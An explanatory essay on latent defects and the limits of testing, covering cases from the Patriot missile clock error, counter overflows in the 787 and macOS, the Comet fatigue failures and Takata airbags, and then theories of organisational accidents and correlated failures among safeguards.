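On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting the nearby air base had been running for over 100 hours and did not fire at the missile. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, traced the failure to how the battery's computer handled time.

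The computer counted tenths of a second from the moment operators switched it on, and multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 is a repeating fraction, 0.000110011001100…, much as a third is in decimal. The computer had only 24 bits for this number and dropped the remaining digits, which made each tick too short by about 0.000000095 seconds. There are 3.6 million ticks in 100 hours, so, as *The Patriot Missile Failure* explains, the total error was about

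3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 = 0.343 seconds.

After the radar first detected a possible Scud, the computer used the time and the target's speed to predict where the target would be next. The radar then searched only that area, called the range gate. If it found nothing there, the system classified the target as a false alarm. Patriot officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50% or more.

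| Hours running | Clock error, in seconds | Shift, in metres | Shift, as a share of the range gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 3% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

(GAO's distances imply that a Scud travels at 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives elsewhere, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, which is still far too much.)

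Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so the rounding error does not fully explain the failure. If the computer underestimates both times by the same proportion, nearly all of the error cancels. Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* reports why it did not cancel at Dhahran. Programmers had recently added a more accurate way to convert the clock time, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. This partial update made the tracking error worse, because the computer subtracted an inaccurate time for one pulse from an accurate time for another, leaving the full 0.34-second error.

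The Army had bought the Patriot to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft, and expected each battery to run for only a few hours before moving. In the Gulf, batteries stayed in one place and ran for days. Israeli forces attached data recorders to their own Patriot batteries, but US commanders refused to because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

On 11 February the Israelis sent the Army data showing a 20% shift after eight hours. The shift grows in proportion to running time, so the Army could have calculated that it would reach 50%, the point at which tracking fails, after 20 hours. GAO found that nobody used the data to do this. Officials assumed that other users did not run their batteries for eight hours at a time. They released corrected software on 16 February, and on 21 February they warned users about "very long run times" without saying how long that was.

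The correction reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Saǧlam (2016), in *Deadly Round-Off Error*, reports that the cassettes had arrived in Riyadh on the 24th but did not have the highest delivery priority. The battery did not need the cassettes, however, because restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and set the error back to zero. Its crew needed to know that they should restart it at least every 20 hours. By then the defect was no longer latent. (Whether a restart would have saved the soldiers is less certain, since Skeel notes serious doubts about how well Patriots could hit Scuds at all.)

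### Counters that reach their limit

In 2015 Boeing told the FAA that its 787 airliner could lose all its alternating-current power in flight. The aircraft has four main generators, each with a control unit that contains a software counter. After 248 days of continuous power the counter overflows and the unit goes into a failsafe mode. The FAA's directive, in the Federal Register (2015), does not state the counter's size, but a signed 32-bit integer can count only to 2³¹ − 1. If it counts hundredths of a second, it overflows after

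2,147,483,648 ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 = 248.55 days,

which matches too closely to be a coincidence.

If staff switch on all four control units at the same time, all four overflow at the same time, much as both of Ariane 5's guidance units failed together. Some data-storage drives sold by HPE had a similar weakness and failed after 32,768 (2¹⁵) hours. StorageReview's *HPE Announces Critical Firmware Update for Specific SAS SSDs* warned that drives that entered service together would probably fail together. A backup on a drive of the same age would then be of little use.

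Boeing found the 787 fault in laboratory testing more than three years after the aircraft entered service. Airlines were unlikely to find it by accident, because they rarely leave an aircraft powered for eight months. A timer fault in the Airbus A350 appeared after only 149 hours, and investigators found it through failures in service, according to *Integrated Modular Avionics* (2017), a directive from EASA, the European aviation regulator.

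The FAA ordered airlines to switch off the 787's power at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of $85 each time. The interval leaves a margin for error, because an airline that missed one shutdown but made the next on time would still switch the power off on day 240. *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) replaced this routine with a requirement to install new software.

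A similar fault appeared in Apple's macOS in 2026. On 30 March several Macs at Photon, a company that provides messaging software for AI agents, stopped making new network connections 49.7 days after their last restart. Ryan and Evan, in *We Found a Ticking Time Bomb in macOS TCP Networking*, traced the failure to a 32-bit counter of milliseconds, which returns to zero after 2³² milliseconds, or 49 days, 17 hours and 2 minutes. (The Therac-25's one-byte counter returned to zero in the same way.)

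The program updated its network clock only when the new reading was higher than the old one, presumably to stop the clock from running backwards. After the counter returned to zero, every new reading was lower, so the clock stopped. A Mac normally keeps a closed connection's port reserved for 30 seconds before reusing it. With the clock stopped, these reservations never expired, and the Mac gradually ran out of ports.

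Two more of Photon's Macs were due to reach the limit on 1 April, so Ryan and Evan ran a test on them. A script opened and closed about 15 connections every two seconds. Before the overflow, the number of reserved ports levelled off at about 200. After the overflow, the number on one machine climbed to 2,828 by the time the script stopped. Nearly three minutes later it was 2,852, when it should have been close to zero. Existing connections kept working and the machine still answered network pings, so it could look healthy from outside.

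The fault was probably recent, although Ryan and Evan cited user reports suggesting it was several years old. *Tahoe TCP Overflow Bug* (2026) quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who noticed that the relevant lines had entered Apple's published code only six months earlier, and who had run the previous version of macOS for 91 days without trouble. The hosting company greenmini.host reports in *macOS Tahoe networking bug after 49 days uptime* that Apple fixed the fault in version 26.4.

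### Software ageing and preventive restarts

Engineers use the term software ageing for the gradual build-up of rounding errors, unreleased memory and files left open while a program runs. For example, a program that loses 10 megabytes of memory an hour will use up 8 gigabytes in about a month. (AI chatbots can also become less reliable late in a long session.)

In *Software Rejuvenation* (1995), Huang, Kintala and colleagues proposed deliberately restarting such programs before they fail. In their model, a program starts in a robust state and later enters one in which it still works but may crash at any time. Operators can wait for a crash and repair the damage, or restart the program at a convenient time. Restarts help only because the risk of a crash increases with running time. If a program were as likely to crash in its first hour as in its thousandth, restarting it would cause interruptions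 without preventing crashes.

The best restart policy depends on the cost of downtime. Suppose a program crashes twice a year and each crash takes two hours to repair, while a weekly restart takes ten minutes and prevents both crashes. The restarts take 8.7 hours a year, compared with four hours for the crashes. But if an unplanned hour costs $5,000 and a planned hour at night costs $100, the restarts cost $870 a year and the crashes $20,000. In Huang and colleagues' model, operators should either restart the program as soon as it enters the second state or never restart it. This rule is hard to follow exactly because operators often cannot tell when the program has changed state.

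Restarts also remove evidence of defects. The writer Jason Snell, quoted in *Tahoe TCP Overflow Bug*, was sure that the macOS fault had affected the Mac he keeps running at home, and said he usually just shrugged and restarted it. A user who does this has no reason to report a defect, so developers have no report to investigate.

### The Zune's leap-year loop

The Zune 30, a Microsoft music player, stopped working all over the world on 31 December 2008. The player calculated the date every time it started, as a Microsoft engineer explained in *hello w0rld0*, and on that day the calculation never finished, so restarting did not help.

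The clock chip supplied the number of days since the start of 1980, counting 1 January 1980 as day 1. The program had to convert this into a year and a day of the year. CITP's *Debugging the Zune Blackout*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton University, gives the code, which works as follows:

1. Set the year to 1980.
2. If more than 365 days remain, go to step 3. Otherwise stop, because the year is correct and the remaining number is the day of the year.
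3. If the year is a leap year, check whether more than 366 days remain. If so, subtract 366 and move to the next year. If not, do nothing.
4. If the year is not a leap year, subtract 365 and move to the next year.
5. Go back to step 2.

On 31 December 2008 the day count was 10,593. (CITP gives 10,592, which is one too few.) The years 1980 to 2007 account for 10,227 of those days, so the program had 366 days left when it reached 2008.

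| Date | Days left on reaching 2008 | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2008 | 365 | Stops at step 2 with the correct date |
| 31 December 2008 | 366 | Continues at step 2, does nothing at step 3, and repeats forever |
| 1 January 2009 | 367 | Subtracts 366 at step 3 and stops with day 1 of 2009 |

*Zune in the zone* (2009) reports that Microsoft told owners to wait until the next day. Only the Zune 30 failed, because the fault was in software for a part the other models did not use. *Back to Basics* traces the code to the part's supplier, Freescale, but could not confirm this.

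The Zune had gone on sale in 2006, so this was its first 31 December in a leap year. The fault affects one day in 1,461, so a tester who tried 1,000 random dates would have had about a 50% chance of missing it. But a computer could check all of the roughly 22,000 days between 1980 and 2040 in less than a second, and a tester who deliberately chose the last day of a leap year would have needed only one test.

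### Year 2000 and 2038

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year to save memory. In 2000, such a program would calculate that someone born in 1965 was −65 years old. Programs that dealt with future dates failed before 2000. In the late 1990s, some shops' card terminals rejected cards that expired in "00".

Because everyone knew the date of the Year 2000 problem, managers had a deadline and programmers knew what to search for. The US Department of Commerce estimated that American businesses and governments would spend about $100 billion on it. Few serious failures occurred. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent much less and also had little trouble. Defenders replied that those countries used many of the same commercial products, which the suppliers had already repaired. The small number of failures cannot settle this argument, but there is better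 evidence that the danger was real, because teams that set their clocks forward before 2000 saw programs fail. Even so, not every repair was necessarily worth its cost, since it would often have been cheaper to wait for a minor program to fail and then fix it.

The preparation also missed some faults and created others. A hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January 2000, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Staff did not discover the error until May, because the results looked plausible. A faulty repair disrupted data from American spy satellites for about three days. Many programmers had kept two-digit years and made their programs read, for instance, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019. This was quick but only postponed the problem, and some of these programs failed on 1 January 2020.

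The next widely known limit affects computers that store time as a signed 32-bit count of seconds since the start of 1970. The count reaches its maximum at 03:14:07 UTC on 19 January 2038. One second later it becomes negative, and the computer reads the date as 13 December 1901.

By 2026 most of the work on widely used operating systems was complete. Newer computers generally store time in 64 bits, enough for billions of years. Linux developers finished most of the work on its core for 32-bit machines in 2020. Debian, a large Linux distribution, moved nearly all its 32-bit versions to 64-bit time in its August 2025 release, but left out the one for older PCs to keep old programs working. The harder part is equipment that nobody updates, such as industrial controllers, and programs that save the time in a 32-bit field even on a 64-bit computer, and nobody has a reliable count of either.

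Some of these faults can already cause failures. A program that calculates the last payment on a 15-year loan made in 2026 has to handle a date in 2041. An attacker may also be able to trigger a fault early by changing a device's clock. In 2025 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, warned that setting a date too far ahead on certain fuel-tank monitors could stop users from logging in.

### What setting the clock forward can find

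Setting a test Zune's clock to 31 December 2008 would have frozen it in seconds, and the same method works for many Year 2000 and 2038 faults. Testers need to start the clock on the new date and also let it run past midnight into that date, because some faults occur only during the change. They also need an isolated copy of the system, since a false date can make passwords and software licences expire. They have to check the results too, because setting the clock forward in Sheffield would have revealed the fault only if someone had noticed that the ages were wrong.

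This method would not have found the faults in the Patriot, the 787 or macOS, because their counters measured time since the last start rather than the date. Testers can look for such faults by setting the counter itself to a high value. Ryan and Evan think that development testing will not catch these faults because nobody runs a test for 50 days, but setting the counter removes the need for such a long run. Linux developers start the system's main tick counter so that its 32-bit value overflows five minutes after the computer starts, and code that mishandles the overflow fails while somebody is likely to be watching. Patriot testers could similarly have set the clock to 3.6 million ticks and simulated a Scud attack.

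To find a memory leak, testers have to run the program for a long time, or give it work much faster than users would, and measure whether its memory use keeps rising. They can't trigger the leak by changing a single number. Giving the program work faster speeds up a leak that occurs with every request, but not one that occurs once a day.

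## Fatigue and ageing in aircraft, buildings and airbags

Testers can set a software counter to a high value, but they can't instantly age a sheet of metal by ten years. They have to treat the metal in a way they believe does the same damage as ten years of use, and they can be wrong about what causes that damage.

### Why engineers count load cycles

Metal fatigue starts with a tiny crack, often at a hole or a scratch, and each load lengthens the crack slightly until the remaining metal gives way. The damage depends mainly on how many times the metal is loaded and unloaded, so engineers count load cycles instead of hours. An airliner's cabin goes through one pressure cycle per flight, so a ten-hour flight fatigues it about as much as a one-hour flight.

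The higher the stress, the fewer cycles the metal survives. Parts built to the same drawings also vary in how many cycles they survive, and this variation is called scatter. At high stress, the longest-lived part may last at least nine times as long as the shortest-lived, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955).

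### The Comet's test fuselage

The de Havilland Comet, a British aircraft, entered service in May 1952 as the first jet airliner to carry paying passengers. It cruised at about twice the height of other airliners, and the pressure difference across its cabin wall, 8.25 pounds per square inch, was about 50% greater than usual. The Air Registration Board, which set Britain's technical rules, required a cabin to withstand one and a third times its working pressure without permanent deformation. De Havilland tested two sections of cabin to twice the working pressure. The company and the board believed that a cabin that survived this test would not fail from fatigue.

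By the middle of 1952, engineers had begun to doubt that belief. In July 1953 de Havilland took the front test section, which had already been through the overloads and 2,000 cycles at slightly above working pressure, and pressurised it about 16,000 more times. It cracked at the corner of a window that September. The result looked reassuring because de Havilland wanted the aircraft to last 10,000 flights, and no Comet had yet made more than about 800.

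| Fuselage | Pressure cycles | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Front test section | About 18,000 | Cracked at a window corner, September 1953 |
| G-ALYP ("Yoke Peter") | 1,290 | Broke up near Elba, January 1954, killing 35 |
| G-ALYY ("Yoke Yoke") | 900 | Crashed near Naples, April 1954, killing 21 |
| G-ALYU ("Yoke Uncle") | 3,060, including 1,230 in flight | Burst in a water tank, June 1954 |

After the Elba accident, the airline BOAC stopped its Comet passenger services while a committee looked for the cause, which it thought was most likely fire. De Havilland's designers did not suspect the cabin, because they thought the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about it. Engineers modified everything else they could think of. Passenger flights resumed on 23 March, and the Naples accident happened 16 days later.

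The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then tested the whole cabin of Yoke Uncle. Engineers submerged it in a tank, filled it with water and pumped more water in and out to imitate flights, while rams bent the wings to imitate gusts. With air, a burst would have been as violent as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence. Because water barely compresses, the cabin tore without exploding, and the engineers could see where the crack had started. They simulated a two-hour flight in five minutes (Withey, 2019, *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters*). The tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of take-off and landing, so one investigator thought that 3,060 test cycles might correspond to about 2,500 real flights.

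### Why the test section lasted longer

Measurements on Yoke Uncle put the stress at the edge of a window at about 43,000 psi in normal flight. De Havilland had calculated 28,000 psi, but that was an average over two or three inches of skin near the corner. The company doubted the new figure because the 1953 test section had survived twice the working pressure. If the figure was right, the stress in that test would have reached 86,000 psi, and the alloy breaks at about 65,000.

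The overload stretched the metal near the corners past the point at which it springs back, while the skin around it stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin shrank to its old size and squeezed the stretched metal. Each later pressurisation had to overcome this compression before it could put the metal under tension, so the peak stress was lower than in a new aircraft. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls this process cold-working. The overload therefore made the test section more resistant to fatigue than the Comets in service, which had never been under such high pressure.

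Withey estimates that cracks in the Comet's alloy grew at a rate proportional to the fifth power of the stress, so cutting the stress at the corner by 30% would make the test section last six times as long. It did last roughly six times as long as Yoke Uncle, and the court called the overloading at least a partial explanation. Scatter could also produce a sixfold difference, but would not easily explain why the test section lasted 20 times as long as Yoke Yoke. The test section also had a stiff bulkhead near its windows, which the real cabin lacked, and nobody could say whether this made it stronger or weaker.

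De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Harper, knew that overloading might lengthen the section's life, but thought the margin was large enough. The court found this reasonable. His judgement was fair for aircraft that had made 800 flights, but it was a weak basis for promising 10,000. With scatter of nine to one, one specimen may last 18,000 cycles and another of the same design only 2,000. To allow for scatter, the Air Registration Board's draft rule of June 1953 would have required 15,000 cycles at one and a quarter times the working pressure. By the fifth-power rule, each of those cycles does about three times the damage of a normal one, so the test was equivalent to about 46,000 normal cycles, whereas the section broke after 18,000.

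The FAA quotes a 1956 British rule that required a fatigue test on a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

### How the crack grew, and what people get wrong about the windows

In his 2019 lecture, Withey used a law published in 1963 to calculate how long Yoke Peter should have lasted. If a crack has length a, and the stress rises and falls by Δσ in each cycle, the crack grows per cycle by

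da/dN = A × (Δσ√(πa))⁵,

where A is a constant for the alloy. He estimated A and the exponent from cracks that engineers had measured in Comets during tank tests. Adding up the growth from an initial length a₀ to a final length a₁ gives the number of flights:

N = ⅔ × (a₀^(−3/2) − a₁^(−3/2)) ÷ (A × π^(5/2) × Δσ⁵).

The calculation gives 1,272 flights for a crack to grow from 1.5 mm to 165 mm at a stress of 128 megapascals (MPa). Yoke Peter had made 1,290 flights.

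The agreement is partly luck, because the result is very sensitive to the inputs. Engineers measured a general skin stress of only 69 MPa, which would give about 28,000 flights. Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, had estimated the initial defect at about 0.1 mm, which gives about 74,000 flights in the 2019 formula. The calculation does explain why nobody noticed the crack. It would have taken about 820 flights to grow from 1.5 to 3 mm, and it was hidden under a reinforcing plate.

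Neither of the Comet failures that investigators could trace began at a passenger window, although popular accounts often blame the crashes on square passenger windows. The windows had rounded corners, though tighter ones than on modern airliners. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* (2017) points out that Yoke Uncle's failure began at an escape hatch. Yoke Peter's began beside a roof window that covered a radio aerial, probably at a bolt hole. Nobody recovered enough of Yoke Yoke to tell where its failure began. Engineers had already studied fatigue for over a century.

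According to the court, the fundamental cause was high stress around all the cut-outs, which left the skin unable to tolerate small flaws. The shape of the openings also mattered, because stress concentrates at tight corners. Withey adds that workers punched the rivet holes instead of drilling them, which caused tiny cracks. The later Comet 2 had rounder windows but still cracked in fatigue tests, starting at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

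### Welded joints in the Northridge earthquake

A test piece can also mislead because it is smaller than the real thing. In a steel moment frame, the beams are rigidly joined to the columns. The ends of the beams are supposed to bend permanently in an earthquake, absorbing energy so that the frame survives. Reis and Bonowitz's *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* describes the standard joint that the building code prescribed for this from 1985 to 1994. Builders welded the beam's top and bottom flanges to the column and bolted its web, the vertical plate between the flanges.

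The magnitude 6.7 Northridge earthquake struck Los Angeles on 17 January 1994. SAC Joint Venture's *Project Description* reports that joints fractured in over 200 welded steel moment-frame buildings, although none collapsed. Ceilings and fireproofing hid many of the cracks. Structure magazine's *welded steel moment resisting frames* describes an engineer who opened a ceiling in Santa Clarita City Hall and was hit on the head by a broken bolt.

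Engineers trusted the joint largely because of laboratory tests that Popov and Stephen ran at Berkeley in the early 1970s. Their beams were 18 and 24 inches deep, and most of the joints bent a good deal before breaking. By the 1990s designers were putting fewer rigid joints in each building and using larger beams, often 36 inches deep with much thicker flanges. Thicker flanges need larger welds, which can contain larger flaws. In the formula above, the expression in brackets measures how hard the load pulls at the tip of a crack. At the same stress, making a flaw four times as long doubles that value. Thick steel also stretches less freely at the crack tip, so it is more likely to snap.

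There had been some warning in 1993, when Engelhardt and Husain published tests of eight joints in Texas. Several of the joints broke after little bending. But in interviews after the earthquake, reported in the SAC Steel Project's *SAC Phase 1 Analytical Studies of Building Performance*, no engineer said they had expected brittle fractures, though a few admitted in hindsight to some doubts about the joint.

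SAC, a partnership of engineering bodies and Californian universities, tested the old joint at full size, and many specimens fractured with almost no permanent bending. Its researchers blamed a combination of causes. The usual weld metal had little resistance to cracking. Welders left a steel backing bar under the weld, and the gap beside it acted like an existing crack. The beams were often stronger than specified, so they put more force on the welds before bending. At the bottom flange, the beam's web also obstructed the welder. SAC Steel Project found that weld cracks were reported there about three times as often as at the top flange.

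In the same survey, about half of the reported weld damage was cracks at the weld root that inspectors had detected only with ultrasound. Engineers later concluded that many of these were flaws left over from construction. If so, the earthquake did less damage than people first thought, and the original inspections missed more flaws.

The programme recommended tougher weld metal, removing the backing bar at the bottom flange, and new joint designs. In one of these designs, builders trim the beam's flanges a short distance from the column so that the beam bends there, which protects the weld. Saunders (2003) explains that codes began to require tested designs after the earthquake. SAC's guidelines were meant to make design simple again.

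### Using heat to speed up ageing

Rubber, plastics and explosives can deteriorate without carrying any load. Engineers often speed this up with heat, because chemical reactions go faster at higher temperatures. In the simplest model, due to the chemist Svante Arrhenius, a reaction that takes place at temperature T₁ in service goes faster at test temperature T₂ by a factor of

e^[(E/R) × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂)].

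The temperatures are in kelvin, R is the gas constant, and E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction's rate depends on temperature. Airbag makers commonly baked inflators at 107°C for about 400 hours, and the table shows how many years at 25°C this represents.

| Assumed activation energy (kJ per mole) | Speed-up | Equivalent years at 25°C |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 78 | 3.5 |
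| 60 | 185 | 8.5 |
| 70 | 442 | 20 |
| 80 | 1,055 | 48 |

The same 17-day test could therefore stand for less than four years or nearly fifty. Engineers can narrow the range by testing at several temperatures and measuring E. But they must still assume that the reaction they measure in the oven is the one that will cause failure in service. If a different process causes the failure, a long equivalent life in the table doesn't show that the part will last. The tank test of Yoke Uncle relied on a similar assumption, that a five-minute flight does the same damage as a two-hour one, but engineers had good evidence for it.

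### Takata's airbag inflators

An airbag inflator is a metal canister containing propellant, which burns in a few hundredths of a second and fills the bag with gas. From about 2000 the Japanese company Takata used ammonium nitrate, which is cheap but absorbs moisture and changes volume when its crystals change form. Takata added another chemical to stabilise the crystals and pressed the propellant into tablets and wafers.

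Over several years, moisture got into the inflators, and daily temperature changes moved it in and out of the propellant. The propellant swelled and became porous. Flame could then spread through the pores and burn much more propellant at once, so the pressure could burst the canister and throw metal fragments at the driver or passenger. Orbital ATK, which investigated for a group of carmakers, reported in 2016 that the failures required this propellant, an inflator that let in moisture, and long exposure to repeated heat and humidity.

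A 400-hour bake reproduces this process poorly. It heats and cools the inflator once, whereas ten years in a parked car do so about 3,650 times. Dry heat also adds no moisture and may remove some. Testers can add humidity and temperature cycles, but moisture moves slowly through seals and propellant, and shorter cycles may not give it enough time. An inflator could therefore pass a test meant to represent its whole life and still become dangerous after a decade in Florida.

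Manufacturing errors also seemed a plausible cause in the early investigations. When Honda began recalling cars in 2008, Takata blamed errors such as a press that had not compacted the propellant enough, and the first recall covered only about 4,000 cars. The recalls grew as inflators without those errors also burst. Tests of inflators taken from old cars gave much clearer evidence than artificial ageing did. In 2016 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, said that inflators in some Hondas from 2001 to 2003 had a chance as high as 50% of rupturing when the airbag deployed.

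Takata also concealed evidence. In 2017 it pleaded guilty to wire fraud in the United States and agreed to pay $1 billion. It admitted giving carmakers false test reports from about 2000 onwards and hiding that some inflators had burst during testing. The slow ageing was a latent defect at first, and the plea does not show that Takata knew in 2000 what ten years of humidity would do. But the ruptures in testing were not latent, because Takata had seen this most dangerous kind of failure before most of the inflators went on sale. Carmakers could not judge the risk because they had false data.

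American recalls covered about 67 million Takata airbags. By 2025 NHTSA had confirmed 28 deaths in the United States and counted at least 400 alleged injuries. The airbags have also killed people in Malaysia, Australia and French overseas territories. In 2020 NHTSA decided not to recall tens of millions of later Takata inflators that contain a drying agent. Carmakers' studies of simulated ageing supported that decision, but NHTSA expected the companies to keep checking inflators from ageing cars.

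## Theories of how organisations let defects persist

Takata saw inflators burst in its own tests, and Merck had the heart attack data from the VIGOR trial more than four years before it withdrew rofecoxib. Dishonesty explains some of these delays, but honest and competent people have also tolerated known problems until those problems caused a disaster. Since the 1970s, psychologists, sociologists and engineers have proposed several explanations, which differ on how useful more testing would be.

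### Reason's slices of cheese

The British psychologist James Reason studied sensory disorientation, then human error, and then accidents in large organisations (Larouzee, 2020, *Good and bad reasons*). His 1990 book *Human Error* distinguished two kinds of contribution to an accident. An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system, such as a nurse who injects the wrong drug. A latent condition is a weakness already in the system, such as two drugs with nearly identical labels on one shelf. Wiegmann, Wood and colleagues describe four levels in Reason's theory: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them, supervision, and the organisation's influence.

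Takata's propellant was a latent defect, for example, whereas its practice of giving carmakers false test reports was a latent condition.

Organisations normally have several defences between a hazard and its victims. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, compares them to slices of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm, because the next slice stops the hazard. An accident happens when holes in all the slices briefly line up. In a fuller 1997 version of the model, latent conditions can also open the holes without any unsafe act by front-line staff. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, gives the two space shuttle accidents as examples, since neither crew did anything wrong.

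On this model, pre-release testing is one slice among several, and its holes are the conditions that the tests left out.

### Turner and Perrow

Sherwood Jones credits the British sociologist Barry Turner with starting the study of organisational accidents in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). Turner studied 84 official British accident reports and found that a disaster usually followed a long "incubation period", in which people missed or misunderstood events that contradicted their beliefs about the danger. Often several people each held part of the evidence.

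One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, the Welsh village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school and houses in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Residents had complained about the heap, but they and the officials concentrated on the wet, fine waste that the mine was tipping there. Action on that problem partly satisfied them, while the heap itself remained unstable. Turner called this kind of problem a decoy. The turntable switch that AECL redesigned after the Hamilton overdose looks like another decoy.

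If Turner is right, the evidence often exists before the disaster, and bringing together the results people already have will help more than running another test.

The American sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic. In *Normal Accidents* (1984) he argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and no programme of tests could cover all the combinations. In a tightly coupled system, one failure leads to the next before anyone can work out what is happening. Extra safety devices may make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact.

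Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. Hopkins argued in 2001 that this accident was a poor example of Perrow's theory. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant in 1977, and the operators there had also cut back the water. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors had asked the company to warn other plants, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island. The accident is much closer to Turner's account, because somebody had already seen the dangerous combination.

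### Vaughan and the Challenger seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

Engineers first found an O-ring eroded by hot gas after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design did not allow for any erosion. They investigated and concluded that a ring could lose much more material and still seal, so the shuttle kept flying. When they later found more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, and that doing so had turned an unexpected fault into an acceptable risk. She rejected the popular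 view that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule.

One argument for flying was that the rings had a safety factor of three, because the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring failed in tests. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, objected that a safety factor describes how much extra load a part can take without damage. The normal load was already damaging these rings, so the engineers did not understand the joint well enough to claim any safety margin.

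The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying because the forecast was below freezing. The seals had leaked the most gas on the coldest earlier launch, at 53°F. But a launch at 75°F had also damaged them, so NASA's managers found the evidence inconclusive, and Thiokol's managers withdrew the objection.

The discussion concentrated on flights with damage. The commission later included the flights without any, which required no new tests, and the pattern became much clearer. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged O-rings in these joints, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the seven launches with damage would include all four of the coldest.

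The shuttle's record was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. By the rule of three, 24 flights without losing a shuttle are compatible with a loss rate as high as about 12%, and none of the 24 had launched in such cold. Vaughan's theory suggests that a long series of tests can even reduce safety if people treat each anomaly that causes no accident as evidence that the next will be harmless.

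### Leveson's failures of control

Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, set out a different theory in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). She treats safety as a control problem. Pilots, computer programs, managers and regulators are all controllers, and each relies on information about the current state of what it controls. If that information is wrong, a controller can give a dangerous command, or fail to give a necessary one, while working exactly as designed. Ariane 5's main computer did this when it steered the rocket using a diagnostic pattern as if it were flight data. A system can therefore fail even when every component passes its own tests.

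| Theorist | Why the defect persists | What to expect from testing |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Holes in several defences line up | It helps most when it covers conditions that the other defences miss |
| Turner | People misread the evidence or hold only part of it | More tests help little unless somebody combines the results |
| Perrow | Parts combine in ways nobody foresaw | It will miss some dangerous combinations however long it continues |
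| Vaughan | People get used to anomalies | Repeated success can make people less careful |
| Leveson | Controllers act on wrong information | Tests of separate parts can all pass, so testers must include false information and the people who receive it |

### What a shared cause does to three layers

Suppose a company uses three checks, and each misses 1 defect in 100. If the checks fail independently, the chance that all three miss a given defect is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million.

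Now suppose that a tenth of each check's misses have a cause that defeats all three. For example, all three teams may work from a specification that leaves out the same condition. This shared cause hides 0.1 × 0.01 of defects, or one in a thousand. The remaining misses are independent and add only 0.009³, which is less than one in a million. So the three checks together are about a thousand times worse than they look on paper. More generally, if each check misses a fraction p of defects, and a share s of those misses has a common cause, the chance that n checks all miss a defect is

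sp + [(1 − s)p]ⁿ.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Defects per million that pass three checks | Defects per million that pass four checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.1% | 11 | 10 |
| 1% | 101 | 100 |
| 10% | 1,001 | 1,000 |
| All | 10,000 | 10,000 |

A fourth check helps a great deal if the checks are independent, but hardly at all if even 1% of the misses have a common cause that defeats it too. In that case the company would do better to find the common cause than to add the check. But it usually doesn't know what share of misses have a common cause. Measuring that share directly would require many examples of defects that passed every check, which are the ones nobody has found.

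### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The experiment with 27 versions of one program, mentioned earlier, measured how often separate safeguards fail together. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes how 27 students at two universities, some of whom had worked as programmers, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program examined radar reflections and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests.

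Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared its answers with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. They counted a run as a failure if any of its 241 results was wrong. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct results more than 99.9% of the time.

If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, and three or more less than once. Instead, two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, and three or more on 704. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

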